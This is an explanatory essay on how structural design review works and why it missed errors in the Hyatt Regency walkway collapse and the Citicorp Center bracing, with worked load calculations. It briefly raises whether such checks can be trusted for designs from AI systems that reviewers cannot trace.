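# Design review failures in structural disasters, and what they imply for designs that reviewers cannot understand

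## How a structure is designed, checked and approved

Structural engineers work out whether a building, bridge or other structure can carry the loads that will act on it. They can't test a finished building by loading it until it breaks, so they rely on design review, which means checking the design documents before construction starts. The designer checks the design first, then usually a colleague, sometimes a second firm, and then the local building authority. Inspectors later compare the finished work with the drawings.

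These checks have let serious errors through, even in designs that any competent engineer could follow. A few lines of arithmetic would have been enough to check the connection that gave way in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people. Lawrence (2023), in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, writes as a director of the engineering firm Arup that formal checks are "very unlikely to catch all the mistakes in a building design". Lawrence also warns that designers can now go straight to computer models so detailed that they are sometimes almost impossible to understand or check. If checks miss errors in designs that people can understand, how far can anyone trust them for designs that people cannot, such as one from an AI system whose working no reviewer can trace? It helps to know first what the checks are and what each one could find.

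### From concept to construction

Suppose a team is designing a small structure, a viewing platform that hangs from the roof beams of a public library on steel rods. The engineer of record leads the team and takes legal responsibility for the design by sealing its drawings. The team starts with a concept (four rods, one at each corner), then develops a scheme with rough sizes worked out by hand. Lawrence counts these early stages as part of the checking. The later, detailed computer model should show the same overall behaviour as the simple model from these stages, and a team that skipped the simple model has nothing to compare the detailed one with.

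The design team then does the full calculations and prepares the drawings from them. The builder works from the drawings and may never see the calculations, so an assumption missing from the drawings may not reach the builder. Someone in the firm reviews the package before it goes to the client, and the engineer of record seals it.

A building official then reviews the drawings against the building code and issues a permit. The depth of this review depends on the place and the building. *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering* (Crocker and Eatherton, 2023) describes how state engineers in California review the plans of hospitals and often join the project early to set special requirements. For a library platform, the official is more likely to confirm that the right loads and code clauses appear than to redo the calculations.

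The engineer's drawings do not show every part in enough detail for a workshop to cut it. The fabricator, the company that makes the steelwork, therefore produces shop drawings that do, and sends them to the engineer for review. The shop drawings may include changes the fabricator made to simplify its work. On some jobs the engineer also delegates the design of a whole item, such as a staircase, to an engineer at another firm, who seals that design separately.

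The last step is site inspection. An inspector compares the builder's work with the drawings, so work that accurately follows a wrong drawing can pass. The design engineer might notice more. CROSS's *Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures* (2022), an article from a confidential reporting scheme for engineers, discusses a report on the need for the original designer to inspect the site regularly.

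### Demand, capacity and the safety margin

Most of the calculations in this process compare demand, the force a part must carry, with capacity, the largest force it can carry before it fails.

Suppose the platform's own weight pulls on each rod with 20 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of two tonnes, and a full crowd adds 30 kN. The expected demand is 50 kN. A designer working to the Eurocodes, the European family of structural design standards, may not stop there. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the head standard, recommends multiplying permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads, such as crowds, by 1.5:

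1.35 × 20 + 1.5 × 30 = 27 + 45 = 72 kN

An unthreaded steel rod 20 mm across has a cross-section of 314 square millimetres. If the steel starts to stretch permanently at 235 newtons per square millimetre, the rod's capacity is 314 × 235, or about 74 kN. The designer must also divide the steel's strength by a separate factor, which Taras (2021) gives as 1.0 to 1.1 for permanent stretching and 1.25 for fracture. At 1.0 the capacity stays at 74 kN, just above the required 72 kN, so the rod passes. The safety margin is the amount by which the code requires capacity to exceed expected demand. Here it is a little under half of the expected 50 kN.

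The rod is one part of what engineers call the load path, the route the crowd's weight takes to the ground. The weight goes from the deck into the platform's beams, through a connection into the rod, up to the roof beam, along that beam to the columns, and down through the foundations into the ground. Each part needs its own comparison of demand with capacity, because even a strong rod can't hold the platform up if the connection beneath it fails.

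### Why the margin leaves gross errors out

Suppose the engineer sized the rods for a platform hanging on four of them, but the final drawings show two. With a full crowd on the platform, each rod would have to carry 100 kN, but it can carry only 74. This is a gross error, meaning a human mistake rather than ordinary variation in loads and materials, and the margin does not cover it. The platform would not fail right away, because each rod carries 40 kN when it is empty and 70 kN with half a full crowd. It would fall when a library event drew enough people to push the load on each rod past 74 kN.

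Until then the platform contains a latent error, meaning an error that is built in but has not yet caused a failure. Smaller errors may never cause one. If the engineer had only underestimated the load, so that each rod carried 60 kN instead of 50, the margin would have covered the difference and nobody would have learned of the mistake. Lawrence points out that an engineer can repeat the same error for years and have an impressive list of completed buildings, all of them flawed. A long record without collapses is therefore weaker evidence of good checking than it seems.

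The code's safety factors provide a margin for variation, such as crowds heavier than expected, steel weaker than expected and formulas that are slightly off. The annexes of *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, a technical report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give probability models for these variations, which engineers can use to calculate how likely demand is to exceed capacity. For a structural member in an ordinary building, the Eurocode's target works out at about 7 chances in 100,000 over fifty years.

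A gross error has no comparable distribution. It may change the demand by a tenth, double it, or omit a failure mode from the calculations. A safety factor large enough to cover a doubling would require far more steel in every rod of every building, and it still wouldn't help if the designer sized the rod but forgot to calculate the connection.

According to BSI, the real frequency of failure depends significantly on human error, which partial factor design (the method of multiplying loads and dividing strengths) does not consider. Two of the drafters, Calgaro and Gulvanessian, call the calculated probabilities notional in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* and write that actual failure rates depend mainly on human errors. Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, cites a wide range of studies that reach the same conclusion about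 what causes failures. The new edition of the standard keeps this exclusion. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee, quotes its note in full: "This document does not make allowance for gross human errors."

BSI acknowledges that most of the factors come from long building tradition and not from statistics. Builders in that tradition made mistakes too, so the factors may include some allowance for error. Nobody can tell from the code how large any such allowance is, and a reviewer would be unwise to rely on it.

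The code mentions error in one other place, its robustness requirement. According to JRC's summary, events such as explosions or the consequences of human errors should not damage a structure out of proportion to their cause. For the platform, this might mean that the loss of one rod should not bring down the whole deck. The requirement limits the harm from an error but does not help anyone find it. It usually adds no work either, because under the new text designers may assume that most structures designed to the Eurocodes are already robust enough.

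### Who checks, and what they can find

Finding gross errors is therefore a job for people. An annex to the 2002 standard sets out measures for supervising design and inspecting construction that, in BSI's words, "aim to eliminate failures due to gross errors". It has three levels of checking, with stricter checks for structures whose failure would do more harm.

| Level | Who checks the design | Typical structures |
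|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person who prepared it | Farm storage buildings, greenhouses |
| 2 | Other people, following the organisation's own procedure | Homes, offices |
| 3 | A different organisation | Grandstands, concert halls |

Site inspection has the same three steps, from self-inspection to inspection by a third party. The annex is guidance, and each country decides how to use it. The new edition, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), also has a guidance annex on design checking, but the first-generation standards remain the default in Britain until 30 March 2028. Under the 2002 annex, designers can raise the load factors by a tenth for the structures that matter most, but other measures, such as stricter checking, are normally preferred. The annex therefore relies heavily on checking, but it gives no figure for how many errors checking at any of the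 three levels finds.

A self-check is good for catching slips, such as a misplaced decimal point or a load copied incorrectly from one sheet to another, but poor at finding misunderstandings. A designer who mistakenly believes that four rods share the load will still believe it on the second reading.

A colleague does not start with that belief and may well ask where the other two rods went. This supervision should catch missing loads, broken load paths and results that look wrong to an experienced engineer. But the colleague probably shares the designer's office habits, software and deadline.

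In an independent check, also called peer review, engineers who took no part in the design are meant to question the design firm's assumptions, including its choice of loads and how it expects the structure to behave. How much they find depends on whether they work these out themselves or only follow the original calculations line by line. According to Lawrence, having to compile the calculations and send them to an outsider also helps the design team feel accountable for them.

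The library platform would most likely fall under level 2. A colleague would look at it, and no outside engineer would have to.

### How much checking firms do

The most useful evidence here on what happens inside firms is a study by Crocker and Eatherton at Virginia Tech, who interviewed 22 engineers from 16 American structural firms. Eleven of the firms had a written review process and five, four of them small, had an unwritten one. The basic routine was much the same everywhere. The designer goes over the work, a reviewer comments on it, the designer makes changes, and the two talk if they disagree. About four in five firms did this before every submission to the client.

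At firms that design buildings, review typically took 5% of project hours, with a range of 3 to 10%. On a 400-hour job that is 20 hours, too few to redo the work, so the reviewer has to sample the places where experience suggests trouble. Engineers most often said they looked hardest at the lateral system, the frames and walls that resist wind and earthquakes (8 of 20 interviews). Only 2 of 20 mentioned whether connections would work. In the three interviews with bridge engineers, review took a much larger share of project hours, 15% in two and 40% in the third, which was with a firm that specialises in complex bridges.

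Firms carried out their full process on 83% of projects on average. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers entered 50% for any firm that said it rarely applied the full process. Several participants described reviews as rushed, and one firm handled tight deadlines by sending the documents out first and reviewing them afterwards.

The engineers reported even less checking of work from outside the firm. Asked how their firms handle shop drawings, 11 of 20 mentioned checking that the drawings matched the design intent, and only 5 said they reviewed each drawing. Four of the 20 mentioned checking the assumptions in delegated designs, which another engineer had already sealed and was liable for. The questions were open-ended, so some engineers may check more than they mentioned.

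The sample is small, and Crocker and Eatherton found their participants through Virginia Tech's alumni and professional contacts, mostly on the East Coast. They expected volunteers to know their firm's process well and to describe it favorably. If so, the typical firm does somewhat less than the participants reported. The study measured time and procedure but did not count errors, so it cannot show how many errors such reviews miss.

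### What "could be understood" means

The cases that matter most here are failures of designs that people could have understood. By this I mean that methods available at the time would have shown the hazard to anyone who applied them, whether or not anyone did. The two-rod platform is a clear example, because a competent engineer with the drawings would find within an hour that a rod with 74 kN of capacity had to carry 100 kN. Designers already work to a similar standard, since the Eurocode assumes reasonable skill and care based on what BSI describes as the "knowledge and good practice generally available at the time".

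This test relies on hindsight, so it can be unfair to reviewers. After a collapse, investigators know which part broke, while a reviewer has to check the whole building without knowing where the error is. A reviewer who missed an error that some method would have revealed was therefore not necessarily careless, but more hours or a better idea of where to look could have brought the error to light. If a design is opaque, meaning that even competent reviewers with enough time cannot trace how it works, extra hours spent reading it would not reveal the error.

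## Checking connections and changes: the Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, a dance drew between 1,500 and 2,000 people to the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The hotel had been open for about a year. Just after seven o'clock, two of the three walkways that crossed the atrium fell onto the crowd. The main account of the mechanics is *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), which the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), a federal laboratory, wrote at the mayor's request. It reports 113 deaths. Later accounts, including *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016), report 114.

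### The walkways and the rods that held them

The walkways joined the hotel's tower to a lower block with a ballroom and restaurants. The fourth-floor walkway hung from the roof, directly above the second-floor walkway. The third-floor walkway hung on its own rods off to one side and did not fall.

Each walkway was about 120 feet (37 metres) long and had four spans. Its ends rested on the buildings, and three steel cross-pieces called box beams supported the floor in between. A steel rod held up each end of each box beam, so each walkway had six rods.

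To make a box beam, the fabricator set two C-shaped steel channels face to face and welded the tips together, forming a hollow box with a welded seam along the top and bottom. The rods, 1¼ inches (32 mm) thick, passed through holes in these seams, and the beam rested on a washer held up by a nut screwed onto the rod. This connection, which failed, carried the whole load from the beam to the rod through the small washer pressing up against the seam, where two thin edges met.

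### How one change doubled the load

The force on the connection follows from the weight of a single span. Working from the contract drawings, NBS put a span's own weight at 73 kN. The design crowd, 100 pounds on every square foot, adds 107 kN, which is the weight of about 150 people. Each box beam holds up half of the span on either side of it, so it carries one span's worth of load, and its two rods share that equally:

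(73 + 107) ÷ 2 = 90 kN

On the contract drawings, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor box beam to the second-floor one, and each beam rested on its own nut. The second floor's 90 kN load travelled up the rod through the hole in the fourth-floor beam without pressing on that beam. The nut under the fourth-floor beam therefore supported only the fourth floor's load, which was also 90 kN.

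The hotel's builders used two shorter rods instead. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other started at the fourth-floor beam, 4 inches (10 cm) further in, and ran down to the second floor. Now the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam itself, and the nut under that beam had to hold up both floors:

90 + 90 = 180 kN

NBS, with less rounding, gives 181 kN. The same effect occurs when two people hang on a rope. If each grips the rope, each holds only their own weight. If the lower one hangs from the upper one's ankles instead, the rope carries the same load, but the upper person's grip has to hold two people.

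The rods carried the same forces in both designs, so a reviewer who checked only the rods would have correctly found no added load. The change added load at one nut on each end of each fourth-floor beam.

### How weak the connection was

NBS could not obtain the original design calculations, and no standard formula covered this kind of connection, so its engineers measured the capacity. They built sixty short lengths of box beam and seven full-length beams, then loaded the rods until the connections gave way. They also tested a beam salvaged from the third-floor walkway. From these tests, they estimated that the six fourth-floor connections could carry an average of 83 kN each.

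American practice at the time was to design for the expected load, using strengths reduced by a safety factor of at least 1.67 for this connection. To meet the building code, a connection designed for 181 kN therefore had to carry at least about 302 kN before failing.

NBS estimated from a television crew's videotape that at most 63 people were on the two walkways on the night of the collapse. The most heavily loaded connection carried about 95 kN, or 31% of the capacity expected under the code, and people accounted for only 11 kN of that. The walkways' own weight put 81 to 84 kN on each connection, about as much as the average connection could hold. The real box beams were slightly heavier than the test pieces and probably a little stronger, which may help explain how the walkways stood for a year.

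When a connection failed, the weld on the lower seam split, the edges of the channels folded upward, and the nut pulled through the beam. The collapse most likely started at the east end of the middle beam. The load on that connection then passed to the others, which had no strength to spare. NBS found that dancing, poor materials and poor workmanship each played no significant part.

### The original detail was already too weak

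In July 2003 two engineers wrote about the collapse in the same issue of a trade magazine. Jim DeStefano told the familiar story, in which the contractor changed a detail that could not be built as drawn and the change affected its strength. Heausler (2003), in *The 1981 Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, called the collapse a case of "no design" because no structural engineer had ever designed the connection. The test results rule out a conclusion that readers could easily draw from DeStefano's version, that the fabricator had spoiled a sound design.

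| | One rod, as drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on the fourth-floor connection | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Capacity expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average capacity, from the tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Tested capacity as a share of expected | 60% | 27% |

With one rod, the connection would have had about 60% of the capacity expected under the code. It could have held 91 kN against a design load of 90 kN, leaving almost no margin. The finished spans also weighed about 8% more than the drawings implied, which raises that load to about 93 kN. The third-floor walkway, whose rods were never changed, was wider and therefore heavier. Its connections had only about 53% of the capacity they should have had.

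The fabricator's change still mattered a great deal, because it meant the walkways could fail with almost nobody on them. With one rod, no connection would have carried much more than 51 kN on the night of the dance, and the walkways would have stayed up. The original error might then have stayed hidden for decades, since 150 people would rarely crowd onto one span.

The rods were also weaker than the code required. The upper length of rod had to carry 181 kN in either version, and NBS calculated that the code allowed only 95 kN on it. This weakness didn't cause the collapse, because the allowed load includes a safety factor and the rods never broke. But a reviewer could have found it much more easily than the weakness in the box beam, using only the rod's diameter, its steel grade and the weight of two spans. Bernhardt adds that the designers had meant to use a stronger steel, which would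 have raised the allowed load to about 155 kN, still too little. Rods of 1¾ inches, the size originally chosen, would have been just strong enough.

### The occasions on which someone could have caught it

The record of who checked what is incomplete. Luth (2000) notes in *Chronology and Context of the Hyatt Regency Collapse* that the litigation kept many of the facts from becoming public, and that some did not come out even in the litigation. Bernhardt relies on Luth's chronology for much of what follows, and the accounts conflict on one important point, a telephone call.

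#### The contract drawings, 1978

The structural engineer was a firm later known as GCE. Jack Gillum was its engineer of record, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. The first scheme stood the walkways on columns, and a later one hung them from the roof. The job was "fast track", meaning construction began before the design was complete. Bernhardt writes that the first project engineer and the senior designer, who knew the design's background, left the firm early on.

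The drawings that GCE issued showed the rod, washer and nut at the box beam but no plate or stiffener to spread the load. NBS took this as a sign that the designers had not given proper attention to such a concentrated force. A reviewer could have seen the omission without any calculation. According to Bernhardt, the early sketch of the connection also left out the loads that the connection had to carry.

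#### The city's review, March 1978

Kansas City's codes office looked closely at how long the walkway steel would last in a fire. The documents the city gave to NBS include six pages of handwritten notes from its routine design review, all on this question. After a meeting with the codes office, the architect agreed to encase the steel in gypsum board, which made up about 13% of the weight of a typical finished span. The board added to the load on the connection that later failed, and NBS could not establish whether the engineers changed anything in the structure to allow for the extra weight.

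#### The shop drawings, January 1979

Havens Steel, the fabricator, began the shop drawings and then passed them unfinished to an outside detailing firm. The drawings showed the connection with no note asking anyone to design it, and in Bernhardt's account, the detailer assumed that somebody already had. Havens had its own checking, but according to the textbook *Engineering Ethics*, a fabricator's checker reviews only the detailer's work. A checker could therefore do the job properly and find every dimension correct without learning whether the connection was strong enough.

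#### The telephone call, early 1979

Havens wanted two rods because a single long one would have needed a screw thread along much of its length to get the fourth-floor nut into place. Accounts differ on whether and how GCE approved the change. Texas A&M University's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, a teaching case that draws on the later licensing hearing, reports that Havens swore it had telephoned GCE for approval, while GCE denied receiving the call. According to Bernhardt, GCE's project manager approved the change on condition that Havens submit it formally, and Havens never did. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, a legal account, reports that Duncan approved the proposal and vouched for it without doing the work he later admitted was needed to confirm it.

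If there was a conditional approval, it put off the engineering check until the only later step, the review of the shop drawings. The reviewer wasn't looking for a change in the load path.

#### The three stamps, February 1979

GCE received 42 shop drawings on 16 February, including the two that showed the new rods, and returned them stamped ten days later. NBS found review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect on the walkway drawings. Someone who saw all three stamps could reasonably have thought that three firms had checked the connection.

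According to *Engineering Ethics*, the engineer's stamp meant that the drawing conformed to the "design concept" and complied with the contract documents. That wording assumes there is a design to compare the drawing with. At GCE a technician compared sizes and materials. STRUCTURE magazine reports that the firm's policy required more than this for connections with no backup, but that neither Gillum nor Duncan reviewed these drawings. The contractor and the architect could assume that the structural engineer had dealt with strength, since that was the engineer's job.

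#### Two technicians' questions, 1979

GCE's technician noticed something odd about the grade of steel in the rods and asked about it. Bernhardt reports that the project manager answered from memory, without going back to the design. The question did not mention the connection, but checking the answer properly would have required comparing the rod's strength with the load on it. That comparison would have shown that a rod that could hold 95 kN was carrying 181 kN.

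A technician at the architect's office came closer to catching the problem. According to RT Specialty's *Construction Concerns*, an insurance-industry article, the technician saw that the shop drawings had two rods where the design drawings had one, and asked why. The structural engineer replied that the designs were essentially the same, which was true of the forces in the rods.

#### Inspection on site, August 1979

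The owner's testing agency inspected bolted connections in August 1979 but, according to its report, could not reach the hanging walkways because of metal decking or "difficulty of position". Better access might not have helped, since NBS found that the finished walkways generally matched the shop drawings. GCE testified that it asked three times for a representative on site and that the owner refused because of the cost. Bernhardt thinks an engineer on site might have noticed the detail. That is possible, but the engineer would have needed to question a connection that matched its approved drawing.

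#### The review after the roof failure, October 1979

On 14 October 1979, a roof connection failed during construction and more than 2,700 square feet (250 square metres) of the atrium roof fell. The collapse gave everyone a reason to look at the atrium's connections. The owner hired a second engineering firm, Seiden-Page, to find out why the roof had fallen. The inspection team's contract dealt mainly with the cause of the collapse and did not require the team to check the design of anything else.

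Gillum wrote to the owner that his firm, GCE, would check the design of every member in the atrium roof. According to Texas A&M, GCE also promised to check all the steel connections in the structures, including those outside the roof. The owner and architect then received reports assuring them that the whole atrium was safe. Bernhardt writes that during GCE's internal check someone again questioned the grade of the rod steel, and nobody followed up. The hearing later found that the engineers had not even spot-checked the walkway connection.

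On 30 October, the architect's site log recorded a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment from the team inspecting the atrium connections. NBS quotes the entry but does not give the comment. The comment may have had nothing to do with the rods, but the entry shows that workers had doubts about that walkway 21 months before it fell.

This last review had the best chance of success. It came after a failure and covered connections in the same atrium, and the engineers had promised to look at all of them. But the owner received a general assurance of safety instead of a list of connections with a calculation for each. Such a list would have shown that the walkway connection had no calculation.

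### Who had to design the connection

The engineers based their defence on trade custom. Bernhardt writes that engineers in the Kansas City area at the time usually left the design of most typical steel connections to the fabricator. This was reasonable, because a fabricator knows what its workshop can make cheaply and can choose typical connections from published tables. In the engineers' view, GCE's drawing was a sketch for Havens to complete. Havens' detailer took the same drawing as finished work, so each firm could believe that the other had designed the connection.

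However, the custom was poorly suited to this connection. It covered typical connections, and NBS found that this one was not among the details suggested in the steel industry's manual. Without tests or a proven method of analysis, nobody could have been reasonably certain of the connection's strength. A fabricator also cannot design a connection without knowing the force on it.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Gillum, Duncan and GCE in February 1984. The hearing ran for 27 days, according to STRUCTURE magazine, and produced 442 pages of findings. In November 1985 the administrative judge found all three guilty of gross negligence. Both engineers lost their Missouri licences, and the firm lost its certificate to practise there. The judge found that the connection detail fell short of acceptable practice and that the engineers had relied too heavily on Havens. Even if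 Havens had failed to review the drawings, the engineers were responsible for the final check. The truth about the telephone call therefore made little difference, because GCE had received the change on paper and stamped it.

The engineers appealed and lost in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, which *Section 6 Licensing by State Board* (2005), a Missouri practice guide, cites as a 1988 decision of the state's Court of Appeals. According to a summary of the opinion by BTW Media, a trade website, the court accepted that custom could allow a fabricator to develop a connection, but only if the engineer told the fabricator what forces the connection had to resist and any restrictions needed to preserve the design. The engineer remained responsible for whether the finished connection was adequate.

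Other bodies judged the engineers less harshly. A grand jury found no evidence of illegal action by the design professionals. The ethics committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) held that the engineer's seal made him responsible for every element of the structural design, and it recommended expelling him. The society's board instead called him "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence, and suspended him for three years (ASCE, 2007). *The Hyatt Horror* (Pfatteicher, 2000) describes the profession's dilemma over how to treat engineers whose hotel was built while the profession was rewriting its codes of ethics.

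Lawyers and engineers still disagree about who designed the connections that failed. A law review article, *When Specialty Designs Cause Building Disasters*, says the fabricator, Havens, did. Heausler says nobody did, so there was no design to communicate, and rejects the common view that communication failed. The record fits Heausler's description better. Havens chose the arrangement of the rods, but no account describes anyone at either firm comparing the force on the connection with its strength before the hotel opened.

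The Missouri rule is also more useful to a design reviewer than the appeal to custom, because it makes one person responsible for each connection, whoever does the calculations. The appeal to custom explains how a connection can end up with no designer.

### Reviewing undesigned details and late changes

A reviewer could have rejected the Hyatt connection just by asking for the calculation and noticing that there wasn't one. They would not have needed to know the connection's strength, which took NBS dozens of laboratory tests to find out. This suggests that reviewers could check a set of drawings by following the load path from the floor to the foundations and writing down, at each connection, the force, the capacity and where both numbers come from. A missing number counts as a finding, even if the drawing looks complete and the connection looks strong.

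Some of the blanks will be legitimate, because the engineer means the fabricator to design those connections. The engineer should then note this next to the connection on the drawing, along with the force it must carry. Such a note would have corrected the outside detailer's assumption in January 1979. The engineer still has to check the fabricator's design against that force. If the connection is unlike anything in the standard tables, the engineer should design it or ask for tests.

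A late change needs a comparison of forces before and after, at every part it touches. For the Hyatt this comparison has four lines:

| Part | One rod | Two rods |
|---|---|---|
| Rod from roof to fourth floor | 181 kN | 181 kN |
| Rod from fourth to second floor | 90 kN | 90 kN |
| Connection at second-floor beam | 90 kN | 90 kN |
| Connection at fourth-floor beam | 90 kN | 181 kN |

An engineer could fill in the comparison within a few minutes. The first three lines show how someone could sincerely call the designs essentially the same, and the fourth shows why the reviewer has to include the connections. The comparison should also start from the original calculation. If anyone at GCE had looked for that calculation to revise it, they would have found that the original connection had none either.

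Approval by telephone is risky even when everyone remembers the call, because the fabricator can start cutting steel while the engineer waits for the paperwork. It is safer for the fabricator to leave the affected parts alone until it has a written answer from an engineer who has made the comparison. Bernhardt similarly concludes that even changes that seem insignificant should go through a process that makes people stop and think about them. Bernhardt also warns engineers not to rely on shop drawing review or the city to find their mistakes, since neither exists for that purpose.

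Questions from junior staff deserve the same care. The technicians at the Hyatt had no authority to reject anything, and both were satisfied with a verbal answer. A reviewer who receives such a question should reply with the page of the calculation that settles it. If there is no such page, the reviewer has found a problem, though perhaps not the one the technician had in mind.

After the collapse, ASCE adopted a report stating that structural engineers have full responsibility for their design projects, according to Texas A&M. A 1984 congressional report called for building codes to require structural inspection of critical components, and the International Building Code now requires this. ASCE's manual on quality in construction projects covers design reviews and shop drawings. Hoke (2011), writing for ASCE, cites the Hyatt collapse to argue that such procedures are part of an engineer's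 ethical duty to protect the public.

How far practice followed is less clear. *When Specialty Designs Cause Building Disasters* argues that the collapse led mainly to contracts that protect design professionals from liability for other firms' specialty designs, rather than to stricter legal control of those designs, which might have saved lives. Such contracts can decide who pays after a failure, but they do not make anyone check the connection. Crocker and Eatherton interviewed engineers about four decades after the collapse, and few mentioned checking connections or the assumptions in delegated designs.

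## Checking the loads: the Citicorp Center and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

A reviewer who compared force with strength at every connection would have caught the error at the Hyatt. But this check is only as reliable as the calculated force, which depends on which loads the designer considered. At the Citicorp Center in New York, the engineers who chose the bolts apparently left out winds that strike a corner of the building, though recent work casts doubt on whether this mattered. The designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State did allow for wind, but the theory in use did not account for the way wind would destroy the bridge.

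### A tower on four mid-face columns

Citicorp opened its 59-storey headquarters in Manhattan in October 1977. A church owned one corner of the block and sold it on condition that the bank build a new, separate church in the same place. To make room, the architect Hugh Stubbins and the structural engineer William LeMessurier raised the tower on four nine-storey columns, with one at the middle of each side instead of at each corner. The corners extend 72 feet (22 metres) beyond the columns, according to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the case famous.

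LeMessurier used diagonal steel braces to carry the load from the corners to a column in the middle of each side. The tower has six stacks of eight storeys, and each side of a stack has two braces that form a V, which makes 48 braces in all. The braces carry half of the building's weight and the whole overturning effect of the wind. A central core carries the rest of the weight.

The steel frame weighed 25,000 tons, compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building, so the tower was light enough to sway uncomfortably. LeMessurier added a tuned mass damper near the top, a 410-ton concrete block on springs and a film of oil. When the building moves, the block lags and pulls against the movement. The damper needed electricity, and he had intended it for comfort, not safety.

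### Face winds and quartering winds

New York's building code required a calculation only for face winds, which blow squarely onto one side of a building, and not for quartering winds, which strike a corner and push on two sides at once. The design podcast 99% Invisible explains that this is enough for most buildings because they are strongest at their corners.

An engineer can estimate the effect of a quartering, or diagonal, wind by splitting it into two face winds at right angles. If the quartering wind has a force of 100, each face wind has a force of about 71. This lowers the maximum load on any pair of columns, because the quartering wind puts about 71 on each pair, while a face wind of 100 acts fully on one pair.

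The braces behave differently. Both pushes lift the corner that faces the wind, so their effects on the braces there add up to 71 + 71, or about 141. The effects also add up at the opposite corner, which both pushes press down. At the other two corners, one push lifts while the other presses down, so they cancel. Half of the braces therefore carry no wind force, and the other half carry about 40% more than in a face wind. LeMessurier reached the same results in 1978, according to *This New York skyscraper had a 1-in-16 chance of collapse* (Holland, 2025). Diane Hartley, a Princeton student who studied the tower for her thesis, calculated a 42% increase.

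### How 40% became 160%

The braces had strength to spare, so the extra 40% was not alarming in itself, but the joints between lengths of brace were more of a worry. The building's weight presses the parts of a brace together while the wind tends to pull some of them apart, so the joint has to hold only the difference between the two forces.

Suppose a face wind pulls on a joint with 100 kN and the building's weight presses it together with 75 kN:

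100 − 75 = 25 kN

A quartering wind pulls 40% harder, but the building gets no heavier:

140 − 75 = 65 kN

The joint now has to hold 160% more than before. I chose 75 kN to match the percentages that Morgenstern reports, which imply that weight cancelled three-quarters of the wind's pull. If the weight had cancelled only half, the force on the joint would have risen from 50 to 90 kN, an increase of 80%. An error in the wind load therefore matters more when a designer relies more on weight to hold a joint closed.

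It also matters where the designer applies the safety factor. Multiplying the 25 kN difference by 1.5 gives 37.5 kN, well short of 65 kN. Multiplying the wind by 1.5 before subtracting the weight gives 150 − 75 = 75 kN, which is enough. Morgenstern writes that this is why the American steel standard included a margin for column joints. LeMessurier found that his New York team had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt from that margin.

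The original design called for welds that would have made the joints as strong as the braces. The steel contractor proposed cheaper bolts, and LeMessurier's New York office accepted them in August 1974, a change during fabrication like the one at the Hyatt. LeMessurier later calculated that each joint needed 14 bolts and had four.

### From a phone call to a secret repair

LeMessurier said he learned of the bolts in May 1978, while planning two towers in Pittsburgh. In June a student phoned to ask about the columns. LeMessurier decided to use the tower in a lecture and, out of curiosity, calculated the effect of quartering winds. In late July he flew to New York and found that his team had considered only face winds when it chose the bolts.

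He then went to see Alan Davenport, who had tested models of the tower in a wind tunnel at the University of Western Ontario. Davenport's group told him that the real increase could exceed 40%, because a storm would also set the tower vibrating. LeMessurier worked through the group's figures joint by joint and found the weakest joint at the thirtieth floor. He believed that if it broke, the whole tower would fall. He calculated that a storm strong enough to break the joint would come on average once every 16 years if the damper lost power, and once every 55 years if the damper kept running.

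LeMessurier told his insurers' lawyers about the weak joints, then the bank and the city. The lawyers brought in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer on the World Trade Center, who refused to count the damper as protection. Crews worked at night from August to October, welding steel plates two inches (5 cm) thick over more than 200 joints. Robertson hired weather forecasters, and the Red Cross helped plan an evacuation of the neighbourhood. On 1 September a hurricane headed for New York, then turned out to sea.

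The bank said in a press release that the engineers had "assured us that there is no danger". City officials who knew the truth told reporters that the work was a precaution based on new weather data. A newspaper strike then ended most of the coverage, and the public did not learn what had happened until 1995.

LeMessurier's own estimates imply a lower chance of collapse by the end of the century than the "100% probability" he later wrote of. A yearly chance of 1 in 16 gives about a 76% chance of at least one storm strong enough to cause collapse in 22 years, and a yearly chance of 1 in 55 gives about 33%.

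### What rests on LeMessurier's word

Documents from the time support some of this story. Hartley's 1978 thesis contains her calculation, and the wind-tunnel report dates from 1975. The repairs certainly took place. LeMessurier also wrote a thirty-page account called Project SERENE. According to ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a book review in a construction magazine, the lawyer and historian Michael Greenburg found the file at Harvard. The account records what LeMessurier believed, but it isn't independent evidence that he was right.

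LeMessurier is the source for the 16-year storm, the four bolts where 14 were needed, and the weak joint at the thirtieth floor. He also said that nobody had told him about the bolts, but ENR reports that a member of his firm's New York partner company held LeMessurier's firm responsible for the switch to bolts.

The student's identity is uncertain too. The Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier*, a widely used teaching case, says that Hartley never spoke to LeMessurier. She dealt with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office, who sent her many of the calculations. She noticed that they lacked the usual initials of a second engineer. She asked for the quartering-wind calculations, which Weinstein promised to send but she never received. He assured her that the building was safe, and she quoted him in her thesis next to figures that suggested otherwise.

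Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student, did speak to LeMessurier by phone. In *Citicorp Building*, he recalls asking about the columns and writes that he "knew nothing about quartering wind loads". His account fits Morgenstern's closely, although he connected the call with the crisis only in 2011, after reading about it.

Hartley's experience matters for design review whether or not she was the student who prompted the calculation, because she asked the right question and, like the technicians at the Hyatt, received reassurance instead of a calculation.

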